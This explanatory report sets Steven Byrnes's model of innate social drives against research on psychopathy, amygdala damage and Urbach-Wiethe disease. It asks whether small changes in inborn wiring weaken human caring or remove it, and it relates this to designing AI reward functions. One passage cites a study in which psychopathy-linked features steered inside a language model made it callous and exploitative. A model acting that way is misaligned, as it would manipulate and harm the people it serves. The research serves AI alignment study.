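# Psychopathy, brain damage and how easily changes in innate wiring upset human caring

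## How caring could depend on inborn wiring, and how to test it

Most people grow up caring about others. They want their friends and children to be well, feel bad after hurting someone, and mind at least a little what happens to strangers. A minority never develop this concern, or lose it. People with psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and antisocial conduct, may understand others well and still treat them as tools. Damage to the front of the brain from injury or dementia sometimes makes a considerate adult indifferent to their own family. In Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, children approach strangers with unusual warmth. Caring seems to depend partly on brain circuits that exist before a child has learned anything. Psychologists, neurologists and geneticists have mostly studied these conditions separately, but they all bear on whether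 a slight difference in that inborn wiring would make people care slightly less or not at all.

Any answer needs an account of how inborn circuits lead to caring, and neuroscience has no agreed one. One of the most explicit accounts comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who set it out in a series of essays that began in 2022.

### A learning brain with inborn drives

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes argues that more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, including the cortex (the folded outer sheet), striatum, cerebellum and amygdala, at first produces output that is useless to the infant and improves only through experience. The genome still supplies much of what these regions need, such as their learning rules and large-scale wiring, but not the content they learn. In his account, the genome specifies the circuits in the rest of the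 brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, in detail, and they function from birth.

These inborn circuits take in sights, sounds, tastes and body states through their own sensory pathways and respond with reflexes, hormones and reward. "Reward" here means a positive or negative signal inside the brain, not the food or blow that triggers it. Byrnes calls the circuits that produce this signal innate drives. Eating when hungry triggers positive reward, and pain triggers negative reward. He thinks humans probably have dozens of such drives.

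Meanwhile the cortex builds a model of the world by predicting sensory input and adjusting the model when a prediction fails. It learns concepts such as "mango", "debt" and "sister" this way. None of them is in the genome, and Byrnes stresses in *Two subsystems* (2022) that the hypothalamus and brainstem have no direct access to them.

Reward then gives the concepts value. When a child bites into a mango for the first time, the taste sets off reward, and whatever the child had in mind just before becomes attractive. From then on the child wants mangoes and may make plans to get one. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls a learned concept that has acquired value in this way a "desire", and says it lasts only as long as reward continues to reinforce it. If mangoes stopped tasting good, the child would gradually stop wanting them.

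An inborn circuit has no concept of "sister", so it is unclear how it could produce reward when a sister is happy. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict its own inborn reactions. For example, seeing a spider sets off an inborn alarm. Learned predictors, chiefly in the striatum and amygdala, come to respond to whatever thoughts tend to accompany the alarm, until hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa is enough to trigger it. On this account, social feeling uses the same mechanism. A predictor trained by a person's own distress also responds, more weakly, when the person thinks of somebody else in distress. This gives the inborn circuits a signal of what the other person seems to be feeling.

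In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes what the inborn circuits do with that reading. His description reduces to a rough formula:

r = g × f × a × p

The reward, r, depends on four variables. The gate g is 1 while someone is thinking of another human being and 0 otherwise. The factor f is positive if the other person registers as a friend and negative if they register as an enemy. Bodily arousal, a, tracks how much is at stake in the encounter, and p is how pleased (positive) or distressed (negative) the other person seems. A friend in pain gives a negative r, so the sight is unpleasant and helping brings relief. An enemy in pain gives a positive r, which is schadenfreude. Byrnes calls this circuit speculative and oversimplified at best, and he can only guess where most of its neurons are. But the formula shows how the circuit could fail in several ways, with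 quite different results.

Innate drives, learning and life experience together turn a newborn into an adult who cares about some things and not others. One can call this whole process a *value generator*. Any change to it, such as a gene variant, a lesion or a copying error, is a *perturbation*.

### How far to trust the model

Byrnes's picture is one contested model among several. He finds it hard to tell what most neuroscientists think of it, since few of them pose the question in his terms. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as agreeing with him about the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker disagree, holding that the cortex contains evolved, specialised modules. This dispute affects how to interpret brain damage, because if Pinker's side is right, a lesion in the cortex could destroy something inborn.

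The evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Byrnes cites research in which structures below the cortex seem to mainly control newborns' behaviour, though he also points out that a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. He is confident mainly because the model keeps producing good explanations of other facts about the brain and behaviour, a reason that will be most persuasive to readers who already like those explanations.

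The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, wrote in the magazine Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details". In its favour he cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if the genome specifies the wiring of those regions in detail. He also cites the discovery of hypothalamic circuits that drive isolated mice to seek company. Those circuits are strong evidence that mammals have inborn social drives, but studies of mice cannot settle whether human compassion has its own circuit.

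### Slightly less, or not at all

The *robust* hypothesis is that small perturbations of the value generator produce small shifts in caring, so that a person feels somewhat less, or for somewhat fewer people. The *fragile* hypothesis is that a small perturbation in the wrong place can remove caring altogether. Under either hypothesis, a large enough change could abolish caring, so a total loss after massive damage does not decide between them. Development may also absorb many disturbances before they have any effect, which biologists call canalization.

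The formula above suggests that the effect of a change in innate wiring could depend on which part of the formula it alters. Halving the arousal term makes a person feel half as much for everybody. If the gate sticks at zero, compassion disappears, and if everyone registers as an enemy, it turns into spite. Yet the change in wiring behind these last two effects might be no bigger than the one that weakens arousal.

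Beren Millidge (2023) gives a good argument that caring is robust in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. Millidge thinks the basic capacity for empathy needs no dedicated circuit. A brain cannot experience every possible situation, so it has to learn to estimate how rewarding a new one would be. An efficient model of the world will represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" with largely the same code, because separate versions of every concept for oneself and for others would take about twice the storage and data. An estimator that generalises smoothly will then carry some of the badness of one's own pain over to hers. On this view, caring is a by-product of the brain's general design, and it weakens gradually towards people less like oneself. Removing it would mean damaging something that the rest of the mind also uses. Consistent with this, Millidge points out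 that psychopaths have other deficits too, including blunted emotion in general and pathological risk-taking.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) with the example of tofu and feta, which look alike. A child who loves tofu may be eager to try feta, but loses that eagerness after one bite. Similarly, somebody else's lunch never fills one's own stomach, so a brain that keeps learning would soon stop valuing it. He grants that some feeling may spill over from self to others in early childhood, but argues that it could not last unless a specific evolved mechanism protected it from correction.

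The main question is whether anything stops learning from correcting the spillover, and Byrnes seems to be right that something does. Adults easily tell their own pain from another person's, yet concern for others lasts a lifetime, so something must be maintaining it. This does not show that caring is fragile. A dedicated circuit can vary in strength like any other part of the body, and Byrnes himself describes people as differing in how strongly a friend's suffering affects them. But if caring depends on a dedicated circuit, someone could lose caring and very little else.

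The question matters for AI because Byrnes and others have suggested giving a future general AI a reward function modelled on human social drives. Any such copy would contain errors, which might leave the AI only slightly less kind than a person, or without any concern for people.

### Where to look in the brain

Three regions come up again and again in research on the loss of caring.

| Region | Position | Main functions | Place in Byrnes's model |
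|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Base of the brain, running down into the spinal cord | Hunger, body temperature, hormones, arousal, basic reactions | Home of the innate drives |
| Amygdala | A pair of structures deep in the temporal lobes | Fear, noticing emotional signals | Learned predictors that connect sights and sounds to inborn reactions |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Lower middle part of the frontal lobe | Linking situations to their learned emotional value | Part of the learning system; predictors of felt emotion may sit in or near it |

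The amygdala is in the last column because Byrnes counts it as part of the brain that learns. This may surprise readers who know it as the brain's built-in fear centre. Byrnes says his more specific placements, with one set of predictors in the amygdala and another somewhere in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, are guesses.

### What "caring" covers

The word "empathy" covers several abilities, and a person can have one without the others. *Affective empathy* is sharing or being moved by another person's feeling. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what someone thinks or feels, with or without being moved. *Empathic concern* is wanting the other person to be well, for that person's sake, and is the closest of the three to the ordinary meaning of "caring". Millidge describes a similar division in neuroscience. Shared feeling draws on regions such as the insula and anterior cingulate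 cortex, which are also involved in one's own pain. Working out what others think or feel depends more on the temporoparietal junction, towards the back and side of the brain, while the motivation to help involves midbrain reward areas and the prefrontal cortex. Lifelike scenes tend to activate these networks together, so a brain scan alone will rarely isolate one of them.

Cognitive empathy should be the hardest of the three to lose through a fault in the drives. Other people are a large part of what a brain has to predict, and modelling their minds is useful whatever one wants from them, so even a torturer can be very good at it.

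Affective empathy is closer to concern but still distinct from it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes points out that a quick, involuntary sense of another person's feeling also contributes to envy and schadenfreude. Sharing a friend's distress can discourage helping, because looking away is often the easiest way to end the unpleasant feeling.

Moral knowledge and self-control also make caring harder to measure. Byrnes writes that he has known a couple of "high-functioning sociopaths" well, and that such people can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being motivated by either. Two acquaintances are thin evidence, but a proper study could look for the same pattern. A criminal record is a poor measure of caring, because someone with very little self-control may hit a friend and feel wretched about it afterwards, while someone with plenty of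 self-control and no concern for anyone may never break a law.

### Five questions for every case

Injuries, gene variants and animal experiments differ so much that a comparison between them needs a fixed set of questions:

- Which part of the value generator changed?
- How large was the change?
- When in life did it happen?
- Did caring go down, go up, or shift towards different people?
- How did the researchers measure caring?

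The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its location. Newly hatched geese become attached to a salient object that they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, normally their mother but sometimes a box or a boot. Byrnes sketches a mechanism in which a learned predictor forms during those hours and then stops updating. If the sketch is right, a disturbance inside the window would change what the gosling follows from then on, while the same disturbance a day later would have no effect. Human caring may have no window that sharp, but the model still implies that early and late disturbances would have different effects. A child born without a social drive would never form the desires that the drive trains, whereas an adult who lost the drive would keep those desires for a while, until they faded for lack of reward.

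The choice of test matters because different tests measure different abilities. Millidge cites experiments in which rats that saw another rat receive electric shocks became more sensitive to pain, which is evidence of shared feeling. He also cites rats that would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. This looks more like concern, since the rats gave up food, although they might have refrained only because they found the other rat's distress unpleasant. Questionnaires are less reliable for people who manipulate others, because they have good reason to answer dishonestly.

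### What a lesion can show

If an adult stops caring about their family after losing part of the frontal lobe, that adult needed the tissue in order to care, but the tissue may not have contained their values. Similarly, cutting the cable between a thermostat and a boiler leaves the house cold, though the cable holds neither the temperature setting nor the heat. In Byrnes's model, a lesion that destroys the learned predictors would leave the inborn compassion circuit intact but with nothing to trigger it.

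For the same reason, damage to the cortex is mainly a test of learned valuation. A patient with vmPFC damage still has a hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to hunger and pain, but has lost part of the system that connects situations to the worth they have acquired over a lifetime. If caring collapses, we can infer that adult caring relies on this system, but we learn much less about what would have happened if the drives had been a little different from birth. This interpretation depends on Byrnes's division of the brain, and anyone who believes in inborn cortical modules will divide it differently.

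Lesions are also imprecise. A stroke or tumour does not stop at the edge of a region, and it can cut fibres that pass through on their way between two other regions. Most lesions destroy tissue outright, which puts them at the far end of the graph, where the robust and fragile hypotheses make the same prediction. Gene variants and ordinary differences between people are more useful for testing the middle of the graph. If a region is gone and caring survives, this shows that a person can care without it. But the timing of the loss matters, because if the region was missing from birth, the rest of the brain has had a lifetime to adapt.

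## Psychopathy

Psychopathy usually emerges during childhood or adolescence without any injury, so researchers have no lesion with a known place and date to study. They have to work backwards from behaviour to whatever differs in the value generator. Most of them have studied men in prison, where people who score high on psychopathy assessments are easiest to find.

### How the checklist works

Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, developed the standard measure of psychopathy, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained rater interviews the person, reads their institutional file, and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2 for no, some or pervasive evidence of the trait. Totals run from 0 to 40, and the usual cut-off for psychopathy in North American prisons is 30. European offenders tend to score lower, so some researchers there use a lower cut-off. *Associations of brain structure with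 psychopathy* (Pieperhoff, Hofhansel et al., 2025) included German men who scored 20 or more.

Eighteen of the items form two groups, or factors. The affective factor has eight items: superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy, and refusal to accept responsibility. The antisocial factor has ten, including impulsivity, irresponsibility, sensation seeking, living off other people, early behaviour problems, and a varied criminal record. Two items about sexual and marital history belong to neither factor. The affective factor is much closer to what this report means by a lack of caring. The two factors correlate only moderately, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 in larger samples.

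A total score therefore mixes callousness with a disorderly life. A man could in principle reach 32 with zeros for lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility, if he scored the maximum on every other item. Few people score this way, but the possibility is a reason to look at the affective factor separately wherever researchers report it.

Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, rated 804 American prisoners on the PCL-R and gave them a questionnaire with separate scales for perspective taking, a form of cognitive empathy, and empathic concern. The 178 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R reported less concern than the 289 who scored 20 or less, even after the researchers adjusted for perspective taking. The difference in perspective taking disappeared once they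 adjusted for concern. High scores on the PCL-R's affective factor were specifically associated with low concern.

At least four earlier studies had found normal concern scores on the same questionnaire. But a manipulative prisoner would presumably overstate his concern, so a gap that appears despite this is probably real.

### Learning from punishment

The psychologist James Blair, whose theory of psychopathy has been among the most influential, proposed that children learn not to hurt others because a victim's distress is unpleasant to watch. The distress works as a punishment, so the child comes to dislike the act that caused it. In his account, someone who learned poorly from punishment, or who barely minded the distress, would never acquire that dislike.

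Blair, Mitchell and colleagues (2004), in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy*, tested how well 19 psychopathic people and 21 others learned passive avoidance, which means holding back from an action that has bad results. Numbers appeared on a screen one at a time, and the participant could press a key or do nothing. Pressing for four of the eight numbers won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number came up ten times, so participants had a chance to learn which ones to leave alone.

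Both groups did better on numbers with larger rewards. But the psychopathic participants pressed more often for the numbers that lost them points, and they were no more careful about losing 2,000 points than about losing one. The comparison group made fewer mistakes as the losses grew.

An older experiment suggests that this is not simply an inability to learn from punishment. Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave 60 prisoners a similar task for money, in two versions. The psychopathic prisoners made more avoidance errors than the others when a response could bring either a gain or a loss, but did as well as the others when the only goal was to avoid losing money.

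The two results support different theories, which Rothemund and colleagues (2012) compare. In Blair's theory, the amygdala and the lower part of the frontal lobe fail to produce a normal emotional reaction to things that matter, while reasoning about what leads to what stays intact. In Joseph Newman's theory, the problem is attention. Once psychopathic people are pursuing a reward, they hardly register information outside that pursuit, including signs of punishment and of other people's feelings. Newman and Kosson's result fits the attention theory better, because the same men avoided losses well when they had no reward to pursue. Blair's result is harder to explain by attention alone, because a loss of 2,000 points ought to be more noticeable than a loss of one. Both experiments were small. Under either theory, psychopathic people seem to learn less readily from punishment than others do,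 depending on the situation.

### Seeing what others see

Drayton and colleagues (2018) showed 106 men in a high-security prison pictures of a room with dots on the walls and a human figure facing one wall. The figure could sometimes see fewer dots than the prisoner. Before each picture, the screen showed a number and an instruction to take either the prisoner's own point of view or the figure's. The prisoner then judged whether the number matched the dots visible from that point of view.

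Most people are slower to report what they see when a figure in the scene sees something different, even though the question isn't about the figure. Psychologists usually take this as a sign that people track what others see without meaning to. The higher a man's PCL-R score, the less the figure's view slowed him down. The opposite effect, in which a man's own view interferes when he reports the figure's, was the same at all scores.

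High scorers could still take the figure's perspective deliberately. *Thinking about Others' Minds* describes the same combination in boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low concern and shallow feeling). Their basic ability to work out what others think seems intact, but they appear less inclined to use it. On this interpretation, psychopathic people consider what another person thinks when it helps them get something, and otherwise don't have to think about what they are doing to that person.

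The experiment has limits as a test of caring. A figure that faces left also draws the viewer's eye left, so a difference in attention could produce the same result without any difference in mind-reading. Counting dots has nothing to do with anyone's welfare. The result does show that a person can perform normally on a test of cognitive empathy and still use the ability much less in everyday life.

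### Empathy on request

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) looked for the same gap in shared feeling. They scanned the brains of a few dozen men, psychopathic offenders and controls, during short films of two hands interacting, in which one might caress, slap or reject the other. The men first watched without any instruction, then were asked to watch again while trying to feel with one of the hands. Finally, the researchers touched the men's own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions were active when each man felt the touch himself.

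During free viewing, these regions responded more weakly in the psychopathic men than in the controls. When participants were asked to empathize with the hand, most of the difference disappeared, including in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. In *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Chang and colleagues (2021) interpret this as evidence that psychopathic people can produce the response but do not do so unprompted.

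Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, found something similar when they showed unpleasant pictures to 67 offenders. High scorers showed less activity than the others in most regions involved in emotion when the men simply looked, but activity rose in every group when the researchers asked them to strengthen their emotional response. Shane and Groat point out that most earlier evidence of emotional blunting came from people who were only looking, which cannot establish what they are able to feel.

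A larger experiment had less encouraging results. Decety and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, showed 121 prisoners pictures of people in painful situations. Highly psychopathic men had close to normal brain responses when they imagined the injury happening to themselves. But when they imagined it happening to somebody else, those who scored higher on the affective factor had weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. Among the most psychopathic men, those with higher affective scores also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which responds to reward. Some of them may have found the thought pleasant, although activity in one region is weak evidence of what anybody feels.

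The two results may differ because the men in Meffert's study were asked to feel with the person being slapped. A man may do this by imagining a slap on his own hand, and Decety and colleagues found that this kind of imagining is nearly normal in psychopathy. If so, the brain response that appeared on request was mostly to his own imagined pain, and it is weak evidence about his concern for the other person.

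Other evidence suggests a weak default. In recordings of brain waves, psychopathic people's first reaction to pictures of suffering looks normal, but the later response that reflects continued attention is much weaker. In an experiment with money, violent offenders became more generous after watching films meant to arouse empathy, but those with high psychopathy scores reacted less to the films and gave less.

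The person on the receiving end may not care much whether someone is unable to respond with care or only weakly inclined to, since caring consists largely of what people notice and do unprompted. But the distinction matters for explaining the cause. If someone can produce these responses when asked, the machinery for them must exist, and the difference more likely lies in what triggers it or in how much the person wants to use it.

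### What brain scans have found

Two theories have shaped the search for a physical cause. Blair proposes that the amygdala and the vmPFC malfunction, so that other people's distress matters little to psychopathic people and they are slow to abandon behaviour that is no longer rewarded. The neuroscientist Kent Kiehl attributes psychopathy to the paralimbic system, a larger group of connected regions that also includes the anterior cingulate cortex. Both men drew on the resemblance between psychopathic people and some patients with frontal damage. If either theory is right, scans should show consistent differences in these regions.

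*Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) pooled 25 studies that measured activity across the whole brain during a task. The right amygdala was more active in psychopathic people, whereas both theories would predict less activity. The analysis reproduced none of the findings of an earlier one, and two of its results, including the one for the amygdala, were the exact opposite. However, it had to exclude 68 studies that examined only regions chosen in advance, and these supplied much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala.

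Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, then reviewed 101 studies, including those that had looked only at chosen regions. They counted 1,573 tests of a link between psychopathy and the activity or structure of the vmPFC and its two neighbours, the anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Of these, 85.4 percent found no statistically significant link.

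| What the tests measured | Number of tests | Null results |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC activity, all studies | 455 | 89.2% |
| vmPFC activity, smallest third of studies (22 people on average) | 203 | 93.6% |
| vmPFC activity, largest third of studies (123 people on average) | 180 | 81.7% |
| vmPFC grey matter, all studies | 98 | 75.5% |
| Anterior cingulate activity, all studies | 434 | 83.2% |

The significant results also conflicted. For the total psychopathy score, 15 tests showed less vmPFC activity and 7 showed more. Deming and colleagues plotted on a common map 14 places where researchers had reported reduced vmPFC activity, and only 4 lay mostly inside the vmPFC.

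A null result can also mean that a study was too small. Studies of vmPFC activity had 63 participants on average. If the true correlation between psychopathy and activity were 0.2, a study of that size would detect it only about a third of the time, so most tests would miss it. The larger studies did find links somewhat more often, as expected if a weak effect exists. Studies that used empathy tasks also found reduced vmPFC activity more often than studies overall (37.5 percent against 13.3 percent, for the total score), though only ten such studies exist. But a study of 63 people would almost never miss a correlation of 0.5. The scans are therefore compatible with a small difference, or with different faults in different people, but they make it very unlikely that most psychopathic people share one large fault.

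Review articles on brain structure in psychopathy have underreported null results. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that 64.1 percent of the 791 results in 38 original studies were null, but only 8.99 percent of the results reported in 45 reviews of this literature were.

The problem is clearest for the amygdala. Of the 13 amygdala results in the original studies, six were null, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and the other two concerned its shape and a more complicated relation to size. The reviews cited amygdala results 116 times, and 3 of those citations were of null results. Reviews that made recommendations for courts were no more accurate than the others.

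Rasmus Larsen, a philosopher of science, concludes in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind. He suspects that some reviewers made the evidence look better than it was, though he grants that honest oversight could have the same effect. He thinks drug use, medication or head injuries might explain the scattered positive findings. Griffiths, Jalava and Larsen worked on both counts, so the counts are not independent. But they registered the 2024 review in advance and published its data, so critics can check it.

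The two most recent structural studies do not quite support such a flat denial. Pieperhoff and colleagues compared 39 psychopathic men with 39 controls of similar age. The psychopathic men's brains were 1.45 percent smaller overall, with no clear concentration of the difference in any one region. Within the psychopathic group, no link between the affective factor and the volume of any region survived correction for multiple tests. However, higher scores on the antisocial factor were associated with smaller volumes in parts of the midbrain, pons and thalamus and in the subthalamic nucleus. Some of this tissue is in the brainstem, where Byrnes places many of the innate drives, but the association was with impulsive and irresponsible behaviour, and the researchers connect it with circuits that control action.

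Radecki and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. In their 804 prisoners, a higher affective score went with a larger cortical surface area in 103 of 360 regions and a smaller area in none. Some of the strongest associations were in the paralimbic regions central to Kiehl's theory, where earlier studies had led the researchers to expect less tissue. Cortical measurements also predicted the affective score to some degree in men whose data the researchers had held back, but they were unrelated to how much concern or perspective taking the men reported.

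These findings are hard to combine, partly because the groups differ. A man who scored exactly 20 would have counted as psychopathic in the German study and as low in psychopathy in the American one. Pieperhoff's controls were members of the public who answered an advertisement, so smaller brains in the offenders might reflect drugs, poverty or injuries as easily as psychopathy. Radecki's study avoids much of this problem by comparing prisoners with other prisoners. With 804 men, it is also the better evidence that some average difference in the cortex exists. But nobody predicted a larger surface or has explained how it could reduce concern for others.

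### Three ways to read the evidence

Blair explains psychopathy as the failure of a specific mechanism. He first proposed a mechanism that inhibits violence at the sight of a victim's distress, and later extended the theory to decision-making because psychopathic people are also bad at that. If he is right, a small change in innate wiring should matter very little unless it affects the circuit that connects others' distress to one's own behaviour. A change to that circuit could remove caring while leaving most of the mind intact. It is unclear from the theory how much caring partial damage would remove, since a half-working amygdala might produce half the concern or almost none.

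The experiments don't fit a complete breakdown well, because so much ability returns when circumstances change or researchers ask for it. Evidence of a general fear deficit is also mixed. Hedrih (2025), in *Violent offenders more likely to perceive ambiguous faces as angry, study shows*, reports that researchers in Germany found no sign of impaired fear processing in violent prisoners, although only 21 of the men scored 25 or more on the PCL-R. A weakened part is still possible, but Blair's reading is then hard to distinguish from the view that people simply vary.

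In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge explains empathy as a by-product of learning what is rewarding, and extends this account to psychopathy. He argues that psychopathic people have poor learned models of what is rewarding or painful, and that weak empathy is one result of these models generalising badly. The quality of such a model can vary continuously, so a small change should reduce empathy a little and also cause visible problems with emotion, risk and learning.

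This prediction fits the evidence poorly. In Blair's task, the psychopathic participants responded to the size of rewards just as the others did. Pieperhoff and colleagues also cite studies in which high affective scores were associated with greater social dominance, higher socioeconomic status and better verbal intelligence, which would be surprising if psychopathic people had a poor grasp of what is good for them. Millidge could reply that the fault mainly affects learning about punishment, which he mentions. But a fault that specific begins to suggest a separate circuit, and he meant his theory to work without one.

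Byrnes set out the third reading in a comment on an online essay about psychopathy and AI. He objected to the word "deficit". Somebody who dislikes scary movies has nothing wrong with their brain, and psychopathic people may likewise have a few "analog dials" at unusual settings. On this reading, they find only slightly unpleasant what most people find very unpleasant, and milder things hardly bother them at all. They may lose points in Blair's game because losing points does not trouble them much, or because pressing the key is more fun. Byrnes suspects that the same indifference would help them win some other games.

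Byrnes explains Drayton's result in the same way. Most people find it rewarding to think about other minds, so they do it constantly until it becomes a habit, but a child who doesn't find it rewarding never forms the habit. Byrnes also suggests, without much confidence, that some psychopathic people are cruel partly to relieve chronic boredom, which would be a separate innate difference from their lack of concern for others.

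This reading fits best with the return of empathy on request, and it is compatible with the scans. A small circuit in the hypothalamus could respond at half its usual strength without any change that an ordinary MRI scan would pick up. But because the theory predicts no visible change, finding none gives it little support. In a rough parallel from AI research, Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, strengthened features linked to psychopathy, narcissism and manipulativeness inside a language model. The model became far more callous and exploitative while its cognitive empathy stayed intact, but the change they made was strong, so the result cannot show what a slight one would do.

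A small difference in innate wiring probably has a small effect at any given moment, but over a whole childhood, the habit that Byrnes describes could magnify it. A child who enjoys other people's happiness slightly less than usual would think about it slightly less often, and so would have fewer occasions for those people to become important. Other children might then avoid the child, which would leave even fewer occasions. Parents and friends could also counteract the difference by rewarding kindness. Byrnes does not work through either possibility, and studies of adult prisoners cannot separate them, because the men who take part have already had decades to develop their habits.

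## People born without fear, without pain, or with different empathy

Studies of psychopathy start with people who show little concern for others and look for what is different about them. Several theories hold that caring depends partly on an ordinary ability, such as feeling fear, feeling pain or sensing what others feel. Researchers can also test these theories by studying people who grow up with little or none of one of these abilities. Most of these people still show concern for others.

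### Life without an amygdala

Blair's theory of psychopathy gives the amygdala a central role, so studying people without one is a way to test it. A few people lack one because of Urbach-Wiethe disease, which develops in people who inherit a faulty copy of the gene ECM1 from both parents. *How does our brain regulate generosity?*, from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, reports fewer than 150 known cases worldwide. Fourie (2020) explains in *Social and economic decision-making in Urbach-Wiethe Disease* that the gene supplies a protein the skin needs, so the usual signs are a hoarse voice and scarred, waxy skin. In almost half of patients, calcium deposits also build up in the amygdala, and the damage gets worse with age.

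The gene defect is inborn, but the brain damage may come later. In a case report, Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023) describe a 19-year-old man who has the disease but no significant calcification in his brain. Some patients may have had a working amygdala for much of their childhood.

The best-known patient is an American woman whom researchers call S.M. Calcium deposits have destroyed nearly all of both her amygdalae, probably from very early in life. She could not recognise fear in photographs of faces. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could draw happy, sad and angry faces but not a frightened one. Researchers later found that she does not look at people's eyes unprompted, but recognises fear normally when told to look at them.

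She also shows very little fear. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) describes a visit to an exotic pet shop. S.M. had told the researchers she hated snakes, but she happily held one for three minutes, and they had to stop her from touching more dangerous ones. Yet she panicked when researchers had her inhale carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain fairly well. An inborn alarm still responds to signals from the body, but the learned link between dangerous sights and the alarm is gone.

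S.M. shows no sign of callousness. *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes her as having profound concern for others. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while living in poverty, and she walked several miles through a severe thunderstorm to comfort a friend. These are stories about one woman, and the one about the coat comes from her, but they are not what one would expect from a psychopathic person. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that German identical twins who had lost most of both amygdalae to the same disease did not meet the criteria for any psychiatric disorder.

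On Byrnes's account, S.M. has lost one set of learned predictors that could signal another person's distress to the inborn circuits. Her concern for others suggests that another route is enough, perhaps the predictors he tentatively places in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex.

Scheffer and colleagues tested more patients, though with less complete damage. They compared 21 people who had lost tissue in one amygdala with 22 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two decks of cards before they saw a picture of a child, often one who looked sad or frightened. If they chose one deck, they had to feel what the child felt and write about it. If they chose the other, they had to describe the child's appearance. In a similar task, they chose between imagining someone else's reaction to a picture and reporting their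 own.

| Group | Chose to share the child's feelings | Chose to imagine another person's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one amygdala | 43% | 37% |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 39% | 32% |
| No brain damage | 52% | 40% |

The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The groups also did not differ on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, though several participants never returned it. The patients with amygdala damage found sharing the child's feelings about as unpleasant as describing the child, whereas the other two groups found sharing the feelings more unpleasant. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that other people's distress may bother these patients less, or that they may be somewhat apathetic, though they chose to engage with that distress about as often as the other groups did.

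This is weaker evidence about inborn wiring than S.M.'s case. The patients were 48 years old on average and had lived with the damage for about 11 years, so most had grown up with two working amygdalae and still had one. The study was also small and could detect only a fairly large difference. Choosing a card that says "feel" also requires much less of a person than giving away a coat.

### Generous in one game, selfish in another

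The largest known group of people with Urbach-Wiethe disease lives in Namaqualand, in the dry north-west of South Africa. Researchers trace their mutation to a family of German settlers who arrived in the 1600s. Jack van Honk, a social neuroscientist at the University of Cape Town, has studied a handful of women from this group for about two decades. Their brain damage is almost entirely limited to the basolateral amygdala, the part used to weigh outcomes. The central-medial part, which drives fast reactions such as freezing or fleeing, responds normally in brain scans.

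Van Honk's team expected these women to be fearless like S.M. but found heightened fear and a high rate of anxiety. A likely reason is that the basolateral part of the amygdala normally restrains the central-medial part. This matters for predicting the effects of a perturbation, because the smaller lesion increased fear instead of producing a milder version of S.M.'s fearlessness. The location of the damage seems to have mattered more than its size, although the women also have a different mutation from patients elsewhere.

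Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, had the women play the trust game. A player receives some money and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the stranger decides how much to give back. The women sent more than most people do, and neither an unusual taste for risk nor an expectation of getting more back explained this. Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019), in *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, found that the women also did not adjust their investments based on how trustworthy their partners were, and kept investing in people who returned little.

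The women were just as inflexible in moral dilemmas. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) asked participants whether they would sacrifice one person to save others. Healthy people often said yes, but the women with this damage refused even when thousands of lives were at stake. Some explained that causing harm "hurts too much."

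*Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that the women were not generous in every game. Five of them and 16 similar women without the disease each named eight people at different emotional distances, from 1 for their closest friend to 100 for a stranger on the street, excluding spouses, relatives and members of their household. In each round a woman received 200 rand, about 11 dollars, and decided how much to share with one of the eight.

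Most people share less as the distance grows, and the decline roughly follows a curve:

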